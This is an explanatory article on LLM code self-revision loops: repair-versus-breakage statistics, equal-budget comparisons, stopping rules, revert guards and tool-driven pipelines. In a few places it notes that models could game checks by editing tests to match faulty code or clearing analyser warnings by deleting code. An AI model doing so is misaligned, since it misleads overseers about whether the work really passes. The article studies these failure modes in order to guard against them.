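Repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance. But three runs on the same 200 programs don't produce 600 independent results, because an easy program will probably do well in all three. We should average each program's runs before comparing across programs. We should also choose the main measure and the final round in advance. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 64%.

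### Eighteen repairs and nine breakages

Suppose that, after five rounds, the loop has fixed 18 of the 80 incorrect programs and broken nine of the 120 correct ones. The number of correct programs rises from 120 to 129, but chance could easily explain that gain.

A sign test considers only the 27 programs whose status changed. If the loop were as likely to add a correct program as to lose one, the 27 changes would be like coin tosses. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9, in either direction, is

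p = 2 × [C(27,18) + C(27,19) + … + C(27,27)] / 2<sup>27</sup> ≈ 0.12,

where C(27,k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of 27. So a loop with no net effect would produce a result this uneven about one time in eight. The estimated gain is 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +9.6.

This doesn't prove that the loop has no effect. At the same rates, 400 programs would have 36 repairs and 18 breakages, which gives a p of about 0.02. If the true ratio of repairs to breakages is two to one, a trial needs somewhat more than 500 programs for an 80% chance of a significant result.

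The net gain also depends on how many programs were correct at the start. The loop repaired 22.5% of the incorrect programs (18 of 80) and broke 7.5% of the correct ones (9 of 120), a net gain of nine programs. If those rates held for a collection that was 95% correct, five rounds would repair about 1.1% of all the programs and break 7.1%, a loss of six percentage points. Readers couldn't predict this loss from a trial that reported only the net gain.

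Even a significant gain over the first drafts wouldn't show that the critique helped. If writing seven fresh drafts for each problem and using the visible tests to choose one yields 135 correct programs with the same compute, the loop's 129 is worse.

### What happens with equal budgets

Few researchers have made this comparison for qualities other than correctness. *Beyond Passing Tests* covers 628 studies of ways to improve generated code. It found no study of a model critiquing and revising its own code that targeted such a quality and gave independent sampling the same budget. Among all iterative methods, it found one comparison, between a loop for improving efficiency and the best of five attempts. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality besides correctness and the one they were trying to improve.

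The review then reports its own comparison on four models, with budgets of four, eight and sixteen calls. Four calls allow one complete round of Self-Refine, and sixteen allow seven. With up to four calls, Self-Refine's code had 0.9 to 4.1 fewer maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines than a single draft, depending on the model, but 4.2 to 5.4 more warnings than the best of four drafts. A study that compared Self-Refine only with single drafts would have reported an improvement on every model.

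Those warnings are a biased measure here because the analysers were also partly used to choose the best draft. On four measures that were not used to choose it (complexity, a model's ratings and two sets of security tests), Self-Refine was significantly better in one of 16 comparisons and significantly worse in eight.

In a broader test on Gemma 4 31B, the review compared 66 published techniques with choosing among several drafts. Only one technique did significantly better on the main measure, while 22 did significantly worse. Chance alone would produce about two significant improvements in 66 comparisons.

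These results are a strong reason to include independent drafts in any trial, but they don't show that such drafts are always better than revision. Self-Refine used only the model's own criticism, whereas the choice among drafts also used visible tests and analysers, so part of the drafts' advantage may come from that extra information. A fairer comparison would let Self-Refine use the same tests and analysers to choose the best of its own rounds.

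The budgets weren't exactly equal either, because the iterative methods often stopped early and used only about 60% of the available calls. More drafts didn't help in every respect, since the correctness of the chosen program fell on both Gemma models as the number of drafts grew. The analysers could pick a draft that had fewer warnings but failed the hidden tests.

### Telling a plateau, a cycle and a trend apart

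Measuring a quality after each round can show whether it has settled, is going back and forth or is drifting. The next table gives invented line counts for three programs.

| Round | Plateau | Cycle | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 52 | 43 |
| 2 | 57 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 | 58 | 52 | 49 |
| 4 | 58 | 47 | 52 |
| 5 | 58 | 52 | 55 |
| 6 | 58 | 47 | 58 |

The first and third programs both grow from 40 lines to 58, so they can be distinguished by their change in length each round, but not by comparing only the first and last versions. The changes shrink to zero in the plateau (12, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0) and stay at 3 in the trend. In the cycle, after the first round, they alternate between 5 and −5, so versions two rounds apart have the same length.

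If the revisions cycle through three versions, each version repeats only after three rounds, so we need to compare each new version with all the earlier ones. Different programs can have the same number of lines, so to find exact repeats we can run every version through an automatic formatter, which removes differences in layout, and then compare the full text.

The share of correct programs stays flat when revisions break as many programs as they fix. Counting fixes and breakages separately shows whether individual programs are still changing.

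Random edits can also look like a trend. Each version inherits its length from the one before, so a few additions in early rounds keep the program longer even if later edits are as likely to shorten it as to lengthen it. The rounds of one program are therefore not independent evidence. It is better to calculate one number per program, such as the change in length between rounds three and ten, and see whether most programs moved in the same direction. If 15 out of 20 grew, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.04.

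Starting at round three keeps the large early changes from making a plateau look like a trend. But a few rounds may not be enough to tell how far a slow change will go, as with the Java files that GPT-5.1 was still editing in round five.

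## When should a loop stop, and what should guard it?

A loop should stop when another round would probably do more harm than good. Nobody can observe that directly, so practical rules use substitutes such as the number of rounds or the critic's approval. The choice of rule matters less if the loop also rejects harmful revisions, because running too long then mostly wastes money.

### How stopping rules fail

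| Stop when… | Too early if… | Too late if… |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed number of rounds is over | a hard fault needs more attempts | the code was already right |
| the critic reports nothing | the critic missed the fault | the critic always finds something to criticise |
| the last change was small | the remaining fault is one character long | the model keeps renaming things |
| a version repeats | random sampling would soon have led out of the cycle | each return differs in a comment or a name |
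| an external signal stops improving | the next attempt would have worked | the signal is noisy and seems to improve by chance |

Stopping at the first approval suits good drafts better than poor ones. In the earlier example, the critic catches 60% of faulty programs and objects to 20% of correct ones, half of the repairs work, and one needless edit in five breaks the program. If the loop stops at the first approval, about 97% of the correct drafts end up correct, but only 42% of the faulty ones do, because each review approves 40% of faulty programs. A set of drafts that starts at 95% correct ends at 94.4%, and one that starts at 70% ends at 80.6%. With repeated revision and no stopping rule, both sets would approach 88%.

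That long-run share, α/(α + β), can also serve as a threshold for stopping. *Looping Is Not Reliability* points out that another round makes things worse on average once the chance that the current program is correct exceeds this threshold. Tests can show whether a program is above or below it. Suppose 70% of the drafts are correct, and the tests pass all of those and a quarter of the faulty ones. A draft that passes is correct with a probability of 0.70/(0.70 + 0.30 × 0.25), or about 90%, so the loop should stop there. A draft that fails is certainly faulty, so another round can only help.

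A loop that makes only small changes or repeats a version is stuck, but its code may still be wrong. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, many of the drafts that never recovered were the same wrong program repeated ten times. Stopping at a small change or a repeat would have ended those runs early and avoided needless revisions, but the user would still have had a wrong program. A repeat is therefore a good time to try a fresh draft or another model.

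### Is three the right number?

*Is Three the Magic Number?* tested how much each additional repair helps. It ran four existing tools (one in two versions) and a simple chat-style loop with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4o-mini. Each loop could make up to ten repairs, using feedback such as compiler errors and failed tests. The table shows how much each repair raised the number of completed tasks compared with the previous step, averaged over the models. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying these averages together.

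| Loop and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Share of the ten-repair gain reached by repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-style loop, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 77% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 67% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 94% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 91% |
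| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 97% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96% |

The paper concludes that the first three or four repairs bring most of the achievable gain, and that improvements fall to nearly zero after five to seven. The pattern of gains across repairs depended more on the tool than on the model. For INTERVENOR, a limit of three repairs would have lost about a third of the gain, so the right limit depends on the loop.

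These results support a limit of about three rounds for repairs that respond to error messages. They provide little evidence about three rounds of revision based on a model's opinion, because a loop that stops when the checks pass doesn't show what another round would have broken. The models were also fairly cheap, and most settings were run only once. The reasoning models that Zhang and Kothari tested kept solving hard problems over ten attempts, so a limit of three could leave more problems unsolved with such models. In the Claude Code team's loop, the three-round limit is instead meant to bring in a person when the reviewer and the author can't agree.

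### Keep a revision only if it is no worse

The last version is often not the best one. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Qwen2.5-7B had to revise its programs three times on 30 repair tasks, even when they were already correct. When it received up-to-date test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two. By then, 84.7% had been correct at some point, so a loop that recognised and kept correct versions would have had a success rate 17 percentage points higher after the same two revisions.

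The usual guard is to run an outside check on the old and new versions and go back to the old one if the new one does worse:

```python
def keep(old, new):
    return (new.compiles
            and old.passing_tests <= new.passing_tests
            and new.serious_warnings <= old.serious_warnings)
```

Here `<=` means that every item in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The revision has to pass every test that the old version passed, and it can't add a serious warning. Comparing totals would be weaker, because it would accept a revision that fixes two tests and breaks a third. Even the set comparison fails if the reviser can edit the tests.

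If the tests catch three quarters of the breakages in the same two-state example, the damage rate falls from 0.04 to 0.01 and the long-run share of correct programs rises from 88% to 97% (0.30/0.31). A collection that starts at 95% correct would gain about half a percentage point in the first round, but would lose 2.3 points without the tests.

A guard can also reject good repairs. If it rejected a quarter of them, the long-run share of correct programs would still be 0.225/0.235, or 96%, but the loop would take longer to reach it, which matters when there are only a few rounds. *Looping Is Not Reliability* compared 270 guarded runs of up to three steps with 270 unguarded ones. In the guarded runs, no program that started out correct ended up broken. But the guarded loop repaired fewer of the wrong programs and missed the target set in advance, which was to make unsafe results rarer without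 losing more than five points of correct ones. This is possibly because the guard accepted only patches that passed every test in an extra set, so it would have rejected a patch that fixed one of two faults.

A rule of "no worse" also lets through changes that make no difference to the check, so a loop can still rename a variable back and forth forever. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* instead requires every accepted revision to lower the weighted count of faults. The loop then can't cycle, because returning to an earlier version would raise the count. But this rule would also reject every useful refactoring whose benefit the count doesn't measure.

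Neither version of the rule protects a quality that the check doesn't cover. If the tests miss one breakage in four, the missed breakages will accumulate over fifty rounds while the final report shows every test passing. Readability or length can also worsen unnoticed when the guard covers only tests and warnings. In the security experiments, a scanner that blocked every new warning did not prevent hidden damage.

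The check's results also have to come from the version being revised. *Looping Is Not Reliability* gave Qwen2.5-14B correct programs along with test reports. The model broke the program in 4 of 135 runs when the report was current, and in 34 when it was a failure report from an earlier, wrong version. In one run with an outdated report, the model changed a program that correctly shifted letters by 4 back to shifting them by 12, a bug that an earlier round had fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) similarly argues that a decision to mark a review concern as resolved should name the revision it applies to, and that a later change that invalidates the evidence should reopen the concern.

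### Loops driven by tools

Some loops use ordinary software to find most of the faults. *LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) combines five such loops for Java. The model fixes compiler errors, then failures on the example tests, then warnings from the static analyser PMD. After that, the system generates more tests and uses mutation analysis to find gaps in them. GPT-4o-mini attempted 164 problems ten times each, with up to five retries per loop, and its code was scored on hidden tests after each stage.

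| After this stage | Problems solved, out of 164 |
|---|---|
| First draft | 117.5 |
| Compiler errors | 125.3 |
| Example tests | 130.4 |
| Static analysis | 130.5 |
| Tests written by the model, with mutation analysis | 132.5 |
| Tests generated by the tool EvoSuite, with mutation analysis | 132.6 |

The share of solved problems rose from 71.65% to 80.85%, and the compiler accounted for about half of the gain. The static analysis stage added almost nothing, but it is meant to make code tidier, which Ravi and colleagues didn't measure. EvoSuite's tests can't expose a misunderstanding of the task because they record what the code already does. Tests written by the model can, but when one failed, the model could change either the code or the test, so it could have changed a correct test to match faulty code.

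One run of LLMLOOP solved more problems than ten separate drafts did between them (76.22%). This comparison may overstate the advantage of revision over fresh attempts, because LLMLOOP's default temperature is zero and the ten drafts were probably very similar. The loop itself raises the temperature by 0.1 when errors persist, which is sensible when a model keeps returning the same program.

A loop that uses the same tool for advice and grading is harder to assess. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Iterative LLM-Based Improvements*, Gonçalves and Maia passed warnings from the analyser SonarQube to GPT-4-mini or Gemini, with a limit of two or five rounds. The number of issues SonarQube reported fell by an average of 58.81% in the Java library Commons Lang, 69.03% in Commons IO and 46.13% in Guava. In Commons Lang, SonarQube's estimate of the time needed to fix the remaining issues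 fell by only 42.08%, so the models mostly fixed the easier issues. The number of issues of the highest severity rose slightly.

More rounds removed more issues. In the repeated Commons Lang runs, issues fell by an average of 71% with a limit of five rounds and 56% with a limit of two. But SonarQube was the only tool used to score the results, and Gonçalves and Maia didn't run the projects' own tests. They checked samples by hand and found no broken behaviour. Their pipeline also analysed each class separately, so renaming a method could break its callers unnoticed.

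The model removed 68% of the issues when simply asked to apply the improvements, but 59% when also told not to lose any functionality. The difference is another reason for caution, because the model may have cleared some warnings by deleting code. Only tests could show whether it did so and whether that explains the difference.

The October 2026 work on formal specifications has better evidence, because its results were graded against known answers. Its system, DRAGO, applies fixed checks to each specification, such as whether a planning problem declares as many objects as the text describes. A model then gets one chance to repair any faults the checks find, and the system keeps the repair only if the number of faults falls. Across five benchmarks and four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 8.7 points higher than when a model diagnosed the faults, and 12.9 points higher than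 with no repair.

DRAGO damaged 1.3% of correct specifications, against 11.8% for the loop with model diagnosis, but that loop also had no guard, so diagnosis alone doesn't explain the difference. In further runs that separated the two, adding the guard to model diagnosis raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average, and replacing the model's diagnosis with the fixed checks raised it by another 7.1. Removing the guard from DRAGO lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 5.1 points, depending on the kind of specification. A guard therefore helps, but it can't make up for a critic that misidentifies where the fault is.

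The fixed checks also raised many false alarms. On the logic problems, they flagged 42.6% of the correct specifications, compared with 90.6% for model review. DRAGO did little damage there because its guard blocked 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken a correct answer. Its main weakness is missing requirements, because a specification that omits a constraint can still run without error. Someone also has to write checks for each new kind of specification.

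### Smaller measures

Letting a model answer "no change" is easy but doesn't work on its own. Wang-Lin and colleagues allowed it in their small-edit experiments, where the models had no tests and didn't know the task, and Gemini still broke 29% of correct programs per round. Qwen2.5-14B could also return the code unchanged, and it rarely broke a correct program when it had a current test report. The option seems to help most when the model has some evidence that the code is fine.

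Another option is to ask the reviewer only for a verdict, then request a fix if it rejects the code. Farrag found fewer false alarms when reviewers gave only a verdict, though nobody has tested this two-step version in a loop. It would avoid some damage, because 28.9% of the fixes that Farrag's reviewers proposed for programs with no known defect failed the tests or didn't run.

Requiring proof for each finding has better support. *TestJack* (2026), a system for auditing coding benchmarks, requires a test that demonstrates each serious finding and downgrades any finding without one to a note. *PROBE* (2026), which concerns bugs found by coding agents, requires more than a working demonstration, because the faulty code must also be reachable in practice. A finding that nobody can demonstrate can still be kept with low confidence. These are rules from the systems' instructions, not measured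 results.

Farrag measured a related filter, first proposed by Jin and Chen. It runs the original program and the critic's proposed fix on the same inputs. If their outputs always match, or the fix fails where the original works, the filter reverses the critic's rejection of the program. It reversed 62 of 195 rejections of programs labelled correct, which lowered the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. It also wrongly reversed 11 rejections of buggy programs. Many of the remaining rejections of programs labelled correct were right, because those programs failed on inputs that the task allowed.

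Showing the critic the results of a few examples helped much less. It lowered false alarms by 1.5 points, and with corrected labels the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. So it may be better to have software act on the evidence than to rely on the critic to do so.

A severity threshold sorts findings into those that block a change and those that only inform a person. DRAGO uses one, and its advisory findings never trigger a rewrite, but none of its experiments tested the threshold separately. The main argument for a threshold is that a style comment can't break anything if it triggers no edit. However, if the prompt indicates that only serious findings count, the critic may label everything serious. Requiring proof for serious findings makes that harder.

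Whether keeping a record of earlier attempts helps seems to depend on what the record contains. Chen and colleagues kept short lessons from rejected revisions, such as an instruction not to delete functions with "validate" in their names. After a rejection, 53% of retries succeeded with these lessons and 23% without them. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* found that keeping the full history of earlier programs made no significant difference. The two studies used different tasks, but the reason for a rejection is probably more useful than another copy of the failed code.

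A narrow goal for each round should limit needless edits, which even strong models make. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted faults with known minimal fixes in 400 problems and found that models such as GPT-5.5 often repaired the fault but rewrote much more than necessary. Each round should still be able to change every line that its goal requires, because Wang-Lin and colleagues' limit of one small edit per round led to more cycles.

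### One pull request from draft to stop

Suppose a shop wants to let customers cancel an order for a refund within 30 minutes of placing it. Before the model writes any code, a developer turns the requirement into tests for cancellations after 10, 30 and 31 minutes and for an attempt to cancel someone else's order. The developer hides a few more tests from the model, makes all the test files read-only for it and allows three rounds of review.

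1. **Draft.** The first version doesn't compile. The model gets the compiler's message and fixes the error, with no critic involved. The next version allows a cancellation after 31 minutes, so the model gets the failed test and fixes that too. Version A passes all the visible tests, and the loop saves it with its results.
2. **First review.** A new session receives the requirement, version A and its test results, and may answer that nothing needs to change. It reports that two quick clicks cause two refunds, that a customer can cancel someone else's order, and that one function is too long.
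3. **Proof.** The critic has to supply a test for each serious finding. The double-click test produces two refunds, so the finding stands and the test joins the suite. The test with someone else's order passes on version A, so the loop drops that finding. The long function becomes a note for the developer.
4. **Revision.** The model's only goal is now to prevent the double refund. Version B does this by refusing any second refund on an order, but an existing test fails because support staff sometimes refund an order in two parts. The loop goes back to version A and records the reason.
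5. **Retry.** With that reason in the prompt, the model writes version C, which allows only one cancellation per order and leaves partial refunds alone. It passes every test that version A passed, as well as the new one, and adds no serious warnings. The loop keeps it.
6. **Second review.** The critic now calls the check for an earlier cancellation redundant. Removing it would make the double-click test fail, so the loop rejects the suggestion. The only other comment is about a name. With no proven fault left, the loop stops after two of its three rounds.

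The developer then runs the hidden tests on version C. If one fails, the developer can give the model its details, but will need a new hidden test for the next version. If the loop had finished its three rounds with a proven fault still unfixed, it would have returned the last version it kept, marked as unfinished.

The developer also reads the change, including the note about the long function, and notices that the 30 minutes start when the customer places the order. Some customers pay by bank transfer a day later, so they could never cancel a paid order. Neither the requirement nor the tests cover this case, so the developer asks the shop when the 30 minutes should start.
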